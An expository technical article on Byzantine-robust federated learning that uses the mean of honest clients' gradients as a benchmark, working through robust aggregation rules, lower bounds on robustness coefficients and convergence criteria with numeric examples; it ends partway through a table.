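# The mean of the honest gradients as a benchmark for Byzantine-robust learning

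## What the omniscient rule computes

Byzantine-robust learning is machine learning in which many machines train one model together and some of them may send false information. Each machine, called a client, uses its own data to compute a proposed correction to the model, and a central server combines the proposals into one update. Ideally, the server would average only the proposals from clients that behave correctly. This average, called the honest mean, is a natural benchmark for methods in this field. The rule that outputs it is called omniscient because it requires knowing which clients are honest, and a real server doesn't have that information.

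### One round of training

A model is described by a list w of d numbers, called its parameters. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model does on the data. The gradient of the loss at w is a vector of d numbers that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this step many times, each time estimating the gradient from a small random sample of the data called a mini-batch.

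The distributed version shares out the work of estimation. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe it as a series of synchronous rounds. The server opens round t by sending the current parameters w_t to all n clients. Client i draws a mini-batch, computes a gradient g_i and sends it back. The server then applies an aggregation rule, a function AGG that turns n vectors into one, and takes a step of size γ_t, the learning rate:

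$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma_t \, \mathrm{AGG}(g_1, \dots, g_n)$$

If a client sends nothing, the server in this model fills in the zero vector. In the classical setting, where every client is honest, AGG is the ordinary average, as in the background section of *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021).

Federated learning applies the same scheme where the data must stay with its owners, such as hospitals or banks. In its best-known algorithm, FedAvg, each client runs several steps of SGD and returns an updated model instead of a gradient, and the server aggregates the models. An aggregation rule works on these vectors just as it does on gradients, so the text below refers only to gradients. FedAvg also usually draws a random subset of clients each round. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) instead has every client take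 part in every round, because a random subset could contain more malicious clients than benign ones, and all the rules it tests assume a benign majority.

A Byzantine client may send any vector. The term comes from distributed computing and covers both malice and malfunction, such as a hijacked machine or a stalled process. Of the n clients, f are Byzantine, and H is the set of the n − f honest ones. A client is honest here if it follows the protocol. A hospital with a small or badly labelled dataset is still in H if it computes its gradient as instructed, whereas a client that flips its labels to damage the model is Byzantine. Not all papers define the two groups this way. Blanchard and colleagues, for example, list biases in how the data is distributed across machines among the possible causes of Byzantine failure. The definition determines whose gradients are included in the benchmark.

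### The honest mean and its objective

The omniscient rule outputs

$$\bar g_H = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} g_i$$

and nothing that a Byzantine client sends enters the sum. Let F_i(w) be the average loss of the model on client i's data. A step along the honest mean is then, up to the noise of the mini-batches, a step of gradient descent on

$$F_H(w) = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} F_i(w),$$

the average loss of the honest clients. The data of the Byzantine clients, if they have any, plays no part in it. The omniscient rule therefore trains the model that the honest clients would have trained had the others never joined. (Some threat models let the set of Byzantine clients change from round to round. H then changes too, and the rule no longer follows one fixed objective.)

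The omniscient rule can weight honest clients equally or by the number of examples they hold. *ProDiGy* (2025) weights each honest client's loss by its number of examples, as FedAvg does, so that every example counts the same. Suppose four honest clients send gradients 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, and the last holds 700 examples while the others hold 100 each. The equal-weight mean is 1.0 and the size-weighted mean is 1.12. Anyone comparing a robust rule with the omniscient one should check that both use the same weights, because otherwise part of the difference will come from the weighting.

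### Five clients, one of them Byzantine

Suppose n = 5 clients train a model with a single parameter w, and f = 1 of them is Byzantine. The honest clients send the gradients 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, and the Byzantine client sends −6. The omniscient rule averages only the honest gradients, which gives 4.0/4 = 1.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, it lowers w by 0.1.

The plain mean of everything the server receives is (4.0 − 6)/5 = −0.4, so the server raises w by 0.04. This moves the model the wrong way, because all four honest gradients are positive, meaning that the loss grows with w. One client in five reversed the step by sending −6, which is not an extreme value.

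The Byzantine client can make the plain mean equal any target U by sending nU minus the sum of the honest gradients. With five clients and honest gradients that sum to 4, this is 5U − 4. The client sends −4 to freeze the model (U = 0), or 496 to move it far away with an aggregate of 100. It must know the other four gradients to hit a target exactly, but without them it can still ruin the round by sending a very large value.

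Reweighting does not help. Blanchard and colleagues proved the point for every rule of the form Σ λ_i g_i with fixed non-zero weights λ_i. If client n is Byzantine and sends

$$g_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i g_i\Big),$$

the weighted sum comes out as U, whatever U is. The only weight that disarms the client is λ_n = 0, and setting it requires knowing which client to silence. The omniscient rule is exactly this kind of weighted sum, with weight 1/|H| on each honest client and zero on the others. As a formula it is no cleverer than the plain mean. Its whole advantage lies in the list of names.

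### The common robust rules

A server without the list can still use a rule that limits how far a few vectors can shift the result. *FedSECA* (2024) states that the output of such a robust rule should be close to the aggregate of the honest clients' gradients, even when Byzantine clients also send theirs. Four rules appear in nearly every comparison. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for experiments in Byzantine-robust learning, credits the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean to Yin and colleagues (2018), the geometric median to Chen and colleagues (2017), and Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum, to Blanchard and colleagues.

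To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n received values in each of the d coordinates and takes the middle one. The result may be a vector that no client sent.

**Trimmed mean.** For each coordinate, the server discards the f lowest and the f highest values and averages the n − 2f that remain. In symbols, with the values of coordinate k sorted as x_(1) ≤ … ≤ x_(n), *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives the output as

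$$\frac{1}{n-2f} \sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(j)}.$$

The **geometric median** is the vector with the smallest total Euclidean distance to the n vectors the server receives. It has no closed formula, so implementations approximate it. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median.

**Krum** scores each received vector by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other vectors. The server outputs the vector with the lowest score. Multi-Krum instead averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors.

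Krum's restriction to near neighbours guards against an attack by two colluding clients. If the server instead picked the received vector with the smallest summed squared distance to all the others, Blanchard and colleagues point out, one client could send a vector so remote that it pulls the average of all n vectors far away from the honest ones, and the other could send that average. The server would pick the average because it is the point with the smallest summed squared distance to the n vectors.

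On the five clients the rules give:

| Rule | What the server must know | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient rule | which clients are honest | 1.0 |
| Plain mean | nothing | −0.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | nothing | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | f | 0.933 |
| Geometric median | nothing | 1.0 |
| Krum | f | 1.0 |

The trimmed mean drops the lowest value, −6, and the highest, 1.2. The 1.2 was honest, and losing it lowers the output to 2.8/3 ≈ 0.933. Whatever the fifth client sends, though, the trimmed mean stays between 0.933 and 1.067. Krum scores each gradient using its 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbours. The two gradients of 1.0 score 0.04, those of 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.08, and −6 scores about 95.

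The three outputs of exactly 1.0 make the rules look slightly more accurate than they are, because the honest gradients in this example are symmetric around their mean and real gradients often are not. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives a simple counterexample, a skewed distribution with mean 1.5 and median about 1.26. If many honest clients drew from it and there were no Byzantine clients, the median would still be well below the honest mean.

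The middle column of the table also raises a difficulty, because papers differ on what the server knows about f. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) lets the server know the number of Byzantine clients if a rule needs it, while *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the server knows neither their number nor their identities. In the second case the server has to guess the number, so *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a separate symbol, f̂, for the number that the rule assumes. In the example, a trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 keeps only the middle value and outputs 1.0, but with f̂ = 0 it trims nothing and outputs −0.4.

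### Who is omniscient

In most of this literature, "omniscient" describes the attacker. *FedSECA* uses the word for attackers who know the server's defence and can see every honest gradient. Xie and colleagues use it to name an attack in which each Byzantine vector is the negative sum of all correct gradients, multiplied by 10^20 in their experiments.

*MixTailor* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defence in which the server picks its aggregation rule at random each round. One of its baselines is an aggregator called "omniscient", which "receives and averages all honest gradients at each iteration". The main experiments have 12 clients, 2 of them Byzantine, so this baseline averages 10 gradients. A few pages earlier, the paper says that Byzantine clients may also be omniscient, so a reader who skims can easily mistake the baseline's accuracy curve for the result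 of an attack.

Other papers call the rule the oracle. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) calls its output the "true mean", computed only from the vectors of non-faulty nodes. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024), which is about combining experts' probability forecasts, uses "omniscient aggregator" for an aggregator that knows how the experts' signals relate to the event and outputs the Bayesian posterior, which doesn't involve excluding liars. Several groups seem to have adopted the term independently. Below, "omniscient rule" always means the rule that outputs the honest mean, and "omniscient attacker" means an attacker who sees all honest gradients.

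### Three gradients that are easy to confuse

The honest mean is an average of mini-batch gradients, so it carries sampling noise. If every honest client used its entire dataset in the round, the average would be ∇F_H(w), the full-data gradient of the honest clients. Each dataset is itself a finite sample from a wider source, such as the patients a hospital could have seen. Averaging the gradients of the honest clients' expected losses over these sources gives a third vector, the population gradient.

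*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for all three levels: ṽ_i for client i's mini-batch gradient, v_i for its full-batch gradient and g_i for the expectation of v_i over the client's data distribution. The distinction matters because the two distances between these levels have different remedies. If the mini-batch errors are independent, with mean zero and expected squared length σ², the expected squared distance from the honest mean to the full-data gradient is σ²/|H|. Larger mini-batches reduce σ², and at full batch this distance is zero. Only more data reduces the distance from the full-data gradient to the population gradient.

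The omniscient rule is given the identities of the honest clients, but not their full-data gradient, so another rule can by luck land closer to that gradient. Suppose the full-data gradient of the four honest clients in the example is 0.9. The omniscient rule outputs 1.0 and misses it by 0.1, while the trimmed mean outputs 0.933 and misses it by 0.033. In that round the trimmed mean is the better estimate of the full-data gradient, even though it is still the worse match to the honest mean.

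Authors differ on which of the three they aim at, and the wording can mislead. In *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, the "true mean" is the honest mean of the vectors sent. Parsa and colleagues bound the bias of their method relative to the "true global mean", which is the average of the population gradients over H. Blanchard and colleagues compare the expected output of Krum with the gradient of the underlying cost function. They assume that all honest clients draw their data independently from one distribution, so every honest client has the same population gradient.

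## Why a server cannot compute the honest mean, and how close it can get

Whichever of these three gradients a server is meant to estimate, it has only the n vectors it receives, and these do not determine the honest mean, because the same n vectors can come from different sets of honest clients with different means. This limits what any aggregation rule can guarantee. The severity of the limit depends on the share of clients that may be Byzantine and on how much the honest clients' gradients differ.

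### One set of messages, two honest means

Suppose five clients send the server 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the server knows that f = 1. If client 5 is Byzantine, every honest client sent 0 and the honest mean is 0. If client 5 is honest, one of the clients that sent 0 is Byzantine, the honest vectors are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the honest mean is 0.25. The server receives the same five numbers either way, so an aggregation rule gives the same output in both cases and is wrong in at least one.

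The server cannot determine from the messages which ones are Byzantine, because a Byzantine 0 is identical to the zeros that honest clients sent. A test for outliers would flag client 5, which may be the only hospital in the group that treats children. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does knowing f exactly, as the server does here.

An output of 0.125 minimises the largest possible error, and it differs from the honest mean by 0.125 in both cases. Choosing the output at random, as MixTailor does when it draws a rule each round, cannot bring the larger expected error below 0.125. Any output X satisfies |X − 0| + |X − 0.25| ≥ 0.25, so the two expected errors sum to at least 0.25, and one of them is at least 0.125.

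The argument rules out a guarantee, but a rule can still compute the honest mean exactly in a particular round, as the median did for the five clients in the previous section. Only the omniscient rule does so in every round.

### The smallest possible κ

To say how close a rule can get in general, one needs a scale for its error. An error of 0.1 is large if the honest clients nearly agree and small if they are far apart. *Fixing by Mixing* therefore measures the squared error against the variance of the honest vectors. A rule F has robustness coefficient κ if, for all vectors x_1, …, x_n and every set S of n − f clients,

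$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_S\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2,$$

where x̄_S is the mean of the vectors in S. The inequality has to hold for every S of that size because any of these sets could be the honest one.

The example above gives a lower bound on κ. Let S be the four clients that sent 0. Their variance is zero, so the right-hand side is zero whatever κ is, and F must output 0. Now let S be client 5 and three of the others. Their mean is 0.25, so the squared error of F's output is 0.0625. Their variance is (3 × 0.0625 + 0.5625)/4 = 0.1875, so κ ≥ 0.0625/0.1875 = 1/3.

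The general proof uses n − f zeros and f ones. The zeros could be the honest vectors, which again forces the output to 0. If the ones are honest instead, f of the clients that sent 0 are Byzantine, and the honest set consists of n − 2f zeros and f ones. Its mean is f/(n − f) and its variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared error by the variance gives

$$\kappa \;\ge\; \frac{f^2/(n-f)^2}{f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2} \;=\; \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

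With 100 clients the numbers develop as follows.

| f | Honest mean if the ones are honest | Honest variance | Lower bound on κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.099 | 0.125 |
| 25 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 2 |
| 49 | 0.961 | 0.038 | 24.5 |

The last row shows why the bound diverges as f approaches n/2. The server must still output 0, because 51 clients sent it and they may be the honest ones. But if the 49 clients that sent 1 are honest, only two other honest clients sent 0. Almost all the honest vectors then equal 1, so the error is close to its maximum while the variance it is measured against is close to zero.

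For small f, the bound is roughly f/n, and existing aggregation rules come within a constant factor of it. According to *Fixing by Mixing*, the trimmed mean does so as long as f/n stays below 1/2 by a fixed margin.

A server that guards against more Byzantine clients than there are cannot guarantee as small an error. Suppose it guards against f̂ = 2 and receives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The three zeros could be the honest vectors, so a rule with finite κ for two Byzantine clients must output 0. If only one client is Byzantine and it sent a 0, the honest vectors are 0, 0, 1, 1, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The squared error is also 0.25, so κ is at least 1, three times the bound for a server that guards against one. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves the general form, κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂) for f̂ ≥ f. Guessing too low is worse, because a rule built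 for f̂ < f may have no finite κ.

### When half the clients are Byzantine

No finite κ is possible when n = 2f. If two of four clients are Byzantine and the server receives 0, 0, 1, 1, the honest clients could be the two that sent 0 or the two that sent 1. In either case the honest clients sent identical values, so a finite κ would require the output to equal their mean exactly, and no single output can equal both 0 and 1. The same problem remains with a Byzantine majority. If three of five clients are Byzantine and the server receives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the two honest clients could be the two that sent 0 or any two that sent 1.

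The error in this case has no upper limit, because the Byzantine clients choose how far away to place their value. If they send 1,000 instead of 1, any output is at least 500 away from one of the two possible honest means. Training fails for the same reason, a result that *Fixing by Mixing* credits to Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021). In *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, Liu, Huang and colleagues trace the limit of one half to Hampel's 1971 work on robust statistics. They exceed this limit only by giving the server a small clean dataset of its own.

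### Candidate means and the ball that covers them

One can also measure a rule's error against the ambiguity of the round instead of the disagreement among honest clients. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, do this by listing every possible answer. For each subset of n − f received vectors they take the mean, which gives one candidate mean per subset. If exactly f clients are Byzantine, one of the candidates is the honest mean. (If fewer are, the honest mean is an average of several candidates.)

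The smallest ball that contains all the candidates is centred at the point whose largest distance to any candidate is smallest, and its radius is that distance. A server that cannot exclude any candidate therefore can't guarantee an error below the radius. Cambus and colleagues score a rule by the worst-case ratio of its output's distance from the honest mean to this radius. The best possible score is 1, which a rule achieves by outputting the centre of the ball.

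For the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, the candidates are 0, from leaving out client 5, and 0.25, from leaving out any other client. The ball has centre 0.125 and radius 0.125, so the best output under this criterion is 0.125, which has the smallest worst-case error. A rule with any finite κ must instead output 0, which is 0.25, or two radii, away from the honest mean if client 5 is honest.

The two criteria disagree because they treat unanimity differently. Under κ, a rule must output the common value of four identical vectors, because if those four clients are honest, their variance is zero and no error is allowed. The covering ball gives the four zeros no special treatment as a group. Cambus and colleagues say that a rule has strong validity if it always outputs v when every honest client sends v, a property that a finite κ implies. They show that no rule with strong validity can guarantee a score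 better than 2. Averaging the n − f vectors that lie closest together achieves 2, because the average is itself a candidate and two points in a ball are at most two radii apart.

On the gradients 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and −6, the ball does much worse. Leaving out −6 gives the candidate 1.0, which is the honest mean. Leaving out one of the others gives −0.7, −0.75, −0.75 or −0.8. The candidates run from −0.8 to 1.0, so the ball has centre 0.1 and radius 0.9. A single Byzantine value has moved the recommended output from 1.0 to 0.1. If the Byzantine client sends −600 instead, the centre moves to about −74, but the score is still 1 because the radius grows along with the error.

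The κ criterion handles this case better. If the honest vectors were 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and −6, their variance would be about 9, and an output of 1.0 would have a squared error of 3.24, only 0.36 times the variance. If the four positive gradients are the honest ones, their variance is 0.02, and the ball's centre has a squared error of 0.81, or 40.5 times the variance. The criterion therefore allows a large error when the honest clients are far apart and almost none when they are close together, which is usually what someone choosing a rule for use under attack wants. Cambus and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of the centre and report that, because of Byzantine outliers, good scores on their criterion did not lead to good training results.

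The radius still helps describe a round, because a server can estimate it without knowing who is honest. Large groups have too many candidates to list (about 1.7 × 10^13 for 100 clients with f = 10), but the server can find their range in each coordinate by sorting the clients' values. The range runs from the average of the n − f smallest values to the average of the n − f largest. Together, these ranges form a box around the candidates, and the radius lies between half the box's longest edge and half its diagonal.

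### Rules that stay within the honest range

Cambus and colleagues add conditions on where the output may lie, to stop an outlier from pulling it away. One of these, box validity, requires each coordinate of the output to lie between the smallest and largest honest values in that coordinate. The coordinate-wise median satisfies it, as does the trimmed mean if f is known, so neither would output 0.1 on the gradients above.

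Box validity can also keep a rule from getting close to the honest mean. Suppose four honest clients send (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and a Byzantine client sends the zero vector. The honest mean is 0.25 in every coordinate. In each coordinate, the server receives four 0s and one 1, and the 1 could have come from the Byzantine client. To guarantee an output within the honest range, a rule must output 0 in all four coordinates, which leaves the model unchanged. The plain mean, 0.2 in every coordinate, is much closer to the honest mean.

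κ doesn't register this as a serious failure. The squared error is 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.75, which gives a ratio of 1/3, exactly the unavoidable minimum for five clients. With 100 honest clients that each have a coordinate to themselves and one Byzantine client that sends zero, the ratio falls to 1/99, yet the rule still outputs nothing of the honest mean. A small κ means that the error is small relative to the differences between honest clients, and those can be much larger than the honest mean itself.

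The same construction proves a lower bound on the score of every rule with box validity. Cambus and colleagues print it in several forms that do not agree. The lemma in the body gives

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\min\left\{\left\lfloor\frac{n-f}{f}\right\rfloor,\,d\right\}},$$

and the construction supports it. One can even drop the factor ½, by measuring the radius from the honest mean instead of between the two most distant candidates, as the proof does. The abstract prints min{(n − f)/f, √d}, with no root over the first term, and this version can't be right. With 10 clients, one of them Byzantine, and 200 dimensions, it gives 9. The body of the same paper proves that one rule with box validity, the Box algorithm, never scores above 2√min{n, d}, which is about 6.3 here.

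An upper bound in the paper, for all rules with box validity, also contains a slip. The proof of Lemma 3.4 compares the box around the candidates with the box of outputs that are certain to satisfy box validity. It correctly shows that each edge of the candidate box is at least f/(n − f) times the matching edge of the second box. Each edge of the second box can therefore be up to (n − f)/f times as long as the matching edge of the candidate box, but the proof goes on to use f/(n − f). Correcting the fraction gives a bound of 2√d · n/f on the score.

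A small example confirms the correction. Suppose the server receives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 with f = 1. An output of 0 satisfies box validity whichever client is Byzantine. If one of the clients that sent 0 is Byzantine, the honest mean is 0.75. The candidate means are 0.5 and 0.75, so the radius is 0.125 and the output is six radii from the honest mean. The final line of the printed proof would allow at most 2.5 radii, while the corrected bound allows 10.

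### The floor on training error

Errors in single rounds would matter less if they cancelled out over the course of training. They need not, because a Byzantine client can cause the same ambiguity in every round. The relevant quantity is the heterogeneity G², a bound on how far the full-data gradients of honest clients lie from their mean:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\|^2\le G^2 \quad\text{for all } w.$$

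*Fixing by Mixing* proves that every learning algorithm has a worst-case error of order (f/n)G². The error is the squared length of ∇F_H at the final model, so it is zero if that model minimizes F_H. The proof uses the same two cases, with loss functions in place of messages.

Suppose four clients have the loss ½w² and client 5 has the loss ½(w − 1)². If client 5 is Byzantine, the honest loss has its minimum at 0. If one of the others is Byzantine and behaves as though ½w² were its true loss, the honest loss has its minimum at 0.25. Every client sends the same messages in both cases, in every round, so an algorithm that stores the whole history has nothing more to go on than one that looks at a single round. It ends at the same w either way. The best compromise is w = 0.125, where the squared gradient is 1/64 in both cases. In general the proof gives

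$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2,$$

which for n = 5, f = 1 and G² = 3/16 is again 1/64. The omniscient rule has no such floor. With full-data gradients it performs ordinary gradient descent on F_H and can reach the minimum in both cases.

The Byzantine client in this construction follows the protocol exactly, but with a made-up loss, so every vector it sends is plausible. In practice, it could do this just by training on data of its choosing.

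*Fixing by Mixing* shows that gradient descent with a rule of coefficient κ reaches an error of at most 4κG², plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds. A rule whose κ is of order f/n is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. Even if a rule achieved κ = f/(n − 2f), the guarantee would be sixteen times the lower bound, and the theory doesn't determine where in that range the best algorithm lies.

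Part of this range comes from the choice between the two criteria. A rule with finite κ follows the four clients that agree, so training ends at w = 0. If client 5 is honest, the squared gradient at w = 0 is 1/16, four times the floor. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves this larger floor for training with any rule that has a finite κ. The floor takes the form f̂G²/(n − f − f̂) when the server guards against f̂ ≥ f Byzantine clients. The result assumes a constant learning rate and excludes runs in which the model never moves.

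The paper also tests the prediction on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Sixteen clients train an image classifier, and the server applies the trimmed mean with f̂ from 0 to 7. In the runs without Byzantine clients, f̂ = 0 is the plain mean of 16 honest clients, so it is also the omniscient rule. In these runs, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 lowers accuracy from 65.6% to 43.4% when the clients hold very different mixtures of classes, but only from 80.2% to 77.9% when the mixtures are similar. This fits a floor that grows with both f̂ and G².

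With four Byzantine clients and very different mixtures, accuracy is 11.5% at f̂ = 3, barely above chance, and 54.6% at f̂ = 4. The Byzantine clients in these runs send only random noise, so the results are weak evidence of how the trimmed mean would perform against a deliberate attack. The accuracy losses without any Byzantine clients don't depend on the choice of attack, and they are the clearest evidence here that trimming as a precaution can by itself make the server do much worse than the omniscient rule.

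### When all clients draw from the same source

If all honest clients draw their examples independently from one distribution, their gradients differ only because their samples are finite. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, give a lower bound for this case. The bound concerns the distance between the trained model and the model with the lowest expected loss on the common source, so its target is the population optimum and not the minimum of F_H. With s examples per client and d parameters, no method can guarantee a distance of smaller order than

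$$\sqrt{\frac{f/n}{s}+\frac{d}{ns}}.$$

This minimax bound applies to the best method on its worst distribution, among distributions whose gradients have bounded variance in every direction. The term d/(ns) is the ordinary error from estimating d parameters with ns examples. It is present even when f = 0, and the omniscient rule has it too. Only the other term comes from the Byzantine clients.

The sum under the root equals (f + d)/(ns), so up to constants, f Byzantine clients raise the bound as much as f additional parameters would. For a model with thousands of parameters, this increase is negligible. A server can therefore, in principle, come close to the omniscient rule when all clients share one source, and Zhu and colleagues describe methods that match the bound up to a logarithmic factor.

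The common rules fall well short of this. According to Zhu and colleagues, the error of the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean is higher by a factor of about √d. A good κ doesn't rule out this loss, because κ measures the error relative to the variance summed over all coordinates. If the noise has variance 1 in each of d coordinates, that sum is d, whereas the minimax bound depends on the variance in a single direction, which is 1.

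The bound also depends on how extreme individual gradients can be. Under stronger assumptions that rule out heavy tails, the term for the Byzantine share shrinks from √(f/n)/√s to (f/n)/√s, a result that Zhu and colleagues attribute to Yin and colleagues (2018). If 4% of clients are Byzantine, the factor in front of 1/√s falls from 0.2 to 0.04.

More data per client makes both terms of the minimax bound smaller. Four times as many examples halve the distance, because each honest gradient moves closer to the common population gradient and a Byzantine client must then send a gradient closer to the honest ones to avoid detection. More data cannot remove the minimum error caused by heterogeneity. A children's hospital that collects ten times as many records estimates its own gradient more precisely, but that gradient does not get closer to the gradient of a hospital for adults.

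Suppose the population gradients of the honest clients have variance 0.04 around their mean, and a single example adds sampling variance of 4. With s examples per client, the expected squared distance of an honest gradient from the mean of the population gradients is 0.04 + 4/s. This distance is 0.08 at 100 examples and 0.0404 at 10,000, and more data cannot bring it below 0.04.

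## Scoring a rule by its distance from the honest mean

Researchers first studied whether a rule's output points roughly the same way as the true gradient, and later how far the output can lie from the honest mean. The distance is better for comparing rules, because two rules can both make training converge while one is far less accurate. The older condition is still worth knowing because many papers state their guarantees in terms of it.

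### The cone condition

Let g be the population gradient, which Blanchard and colleagues assume all honest clients share. A rule meets their condition for an angle α below 90° if

$$\langle \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{AGG}],\, g\rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 \;>\; 0$$

whatever the f Byzantine clients send, even if they choose their vectors after seeing the honest ones. A further requirement limits the second, third and fourth moments of the output's length, so that rare huge outputs cannot undo the progress. *Supplementary proofs*, a technical report on a defence called AggregaThor, restates the condition and proves what it guarantees. With a suitably decreasing learning rate and some regularity of the loss, the gradient converges to zero with probability 1.

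The proof keeps the expected output inside a cone of angle α around g by placing it in a ball of radius ‖g‖ sin α around g. The report describes the condition itself as guaranteeing this cone, but the inequality alone doesn't. If g = (1, 0), an expected output of (1, 100) satisfies the inequality for every α, although it points 89° away from g.

For Krum and Multi-Krum, sin α equals ησ/‖g‖, where σ² is the expected squared length of one client's sampling error and

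$$\eta^2 = 2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right).$$

With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, η is 6 by the formula at the end of the report's proof. (The lemma's statement has a different denominator, which would give 5.4.) The guarantee therefore holds only while the gradient is more than six times as long as a typical sampling error. Gradients shrink during training, so with mini-batches of constant size the guarantee can lapse long before the model reaches a minimum. The convergence theorem avoids this by assuming that the sampling error shrinks along with the gradient.

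The inequality also guarantees little about accuracy, because it constrains only the expected output. The omniscient rule and a rule that returns the gradient of one randomly chosen honest client both have expected output g, so both satisfy the inequality with α = 0. However, the single gradient has n − f times the sampling variance of the honest mean.

Xie and colleagues make the condition stricter by letting the corrupted clients differ from one coordinate to the next. Krum fails this stricter condition because it returns one client's entire vector, and every client's vector may contain a corrupted entry.

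### Expected distance from the honest mean

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, replace the direction with a distance and drop the assumption that all clients share one distribution. Let δ be a bound on the share of Byzantine clients, and let ρ² bound the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors. A rule meets their (δ, c) criterion if

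$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathrm{AGG}-\bar x_H\|^2 \;\le\; c\,\delta\,\rho^2$$

for every δ up to some maximum below one half. The server may know δ but must do without ρ², because the distances between honest gradients change during training.

If δ = 0, the right-hand side is zero, so the rule must return the honest mean exactly. Several common rules fail to do even this. Suppose all clients are honest and send +1 or −1 in nearly equal numbers. The honest mean is close to 0, but Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median all return +1 or −1, whichever is more common.

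Karimireddy and colleagues found the same weakness in training. They split an imbalanced version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, among 20 honest clients so that the clients held different classes. The plain mean, which is the omniscient rule when no client is Byzantine, reached 98.8% accuracy. Krum reached 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. When the clients held similar data, Krum and the two medians all reached at least 97.7%.

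The (δ, c) criterion bounds an expectation, so it suits rules that make random choices, such as shuffling the clients into groups before aggregating. For a deterministic rule, one can require a stronger guarantee.

### The coefficient κ and what it implies

The coefficient κ of *Fixing by Mixing* involves no probabilities. A rule's squared error must be at most κV_H, where V_H is the variance of the honest vectors, for any vectors and any choice of n − f honest clients. The omniscient rule has κ = 0 because it outputs the honest mean. The lower bound of f/(n − 2f) does not apply to it because it receives H as an extra input. The plain mean also has κ = 0 when f = 0, but it has no finite κ if even one client may be Byzantine.

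A finite κ implies the (δ, c) criterion. The proof rests on an identity that expresses the variance through pairwise distances:

$$V_H=\frac{1}{2|H|^2}\sum_{i,j\in H}\|x_i-x_j\|^2.$$

For the honest gradients 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, the squared distances over all ordered pairs sum to 0.64, and 0.64/(2 × 16) = 0.02 is indeed their variance. If every pair has an expected squared distance of at most ρ², the expected variance is at most ρ²/2. The rule's expected squared error is then at most κρ²/2, which equals cδρ² for δ = f/n and

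$$c=\frac{\kappa n}{2f}.$$

The formula shows which rules lose accuracy needlessly when few clients are Byzantine. c stays constant if κ shrinks in proportion to f/n, but grows without limit if κ stays near 1 as f/n shrinks. For example, a rule with κ near 1 has c near 50 when one client among 100 is Byzantine.

The converse doesn't hold, because ρ² depends on the two honest clients that differ most, while V_H averages over all of them. Suppose seven of eight honest clients send 0 and the eighth sends 1. Then ρ²/2 is 0.5 but V_H is 0.109, so the κ bound on the squared error is less than a quarter of the matching c bound. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) uses a related criterion, which bounds the error by λ times the largest distance between two honest vectors. A finite κ also implies this criterion, with λ = √(κ/2).

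κ even yields a version of the cone condition. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, show that the cone inequality holds wherever the honest clients' full-data gradient is longer than √(κ(σ² + G²)), where G² is the bound on heterogeneity. If all clients have the same full-data gradient, G is zero. For Krum with ten clients and κ = 8, the gradient must then be 2.8 times as long as the typical sampling error, compared with 6 times in the older analysis. The two analyses use slightly different versions of Krum, because the one with κ sums the distances to n − f − 1 neighbours instead of n − f − 2.

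### The common rules with ten clients

The table gives κ for n = 10 and f = 2, where no rule can do better than 0.33.

| Rule | Formula without constants | Value | Upper bound with constants | Smallest valid κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
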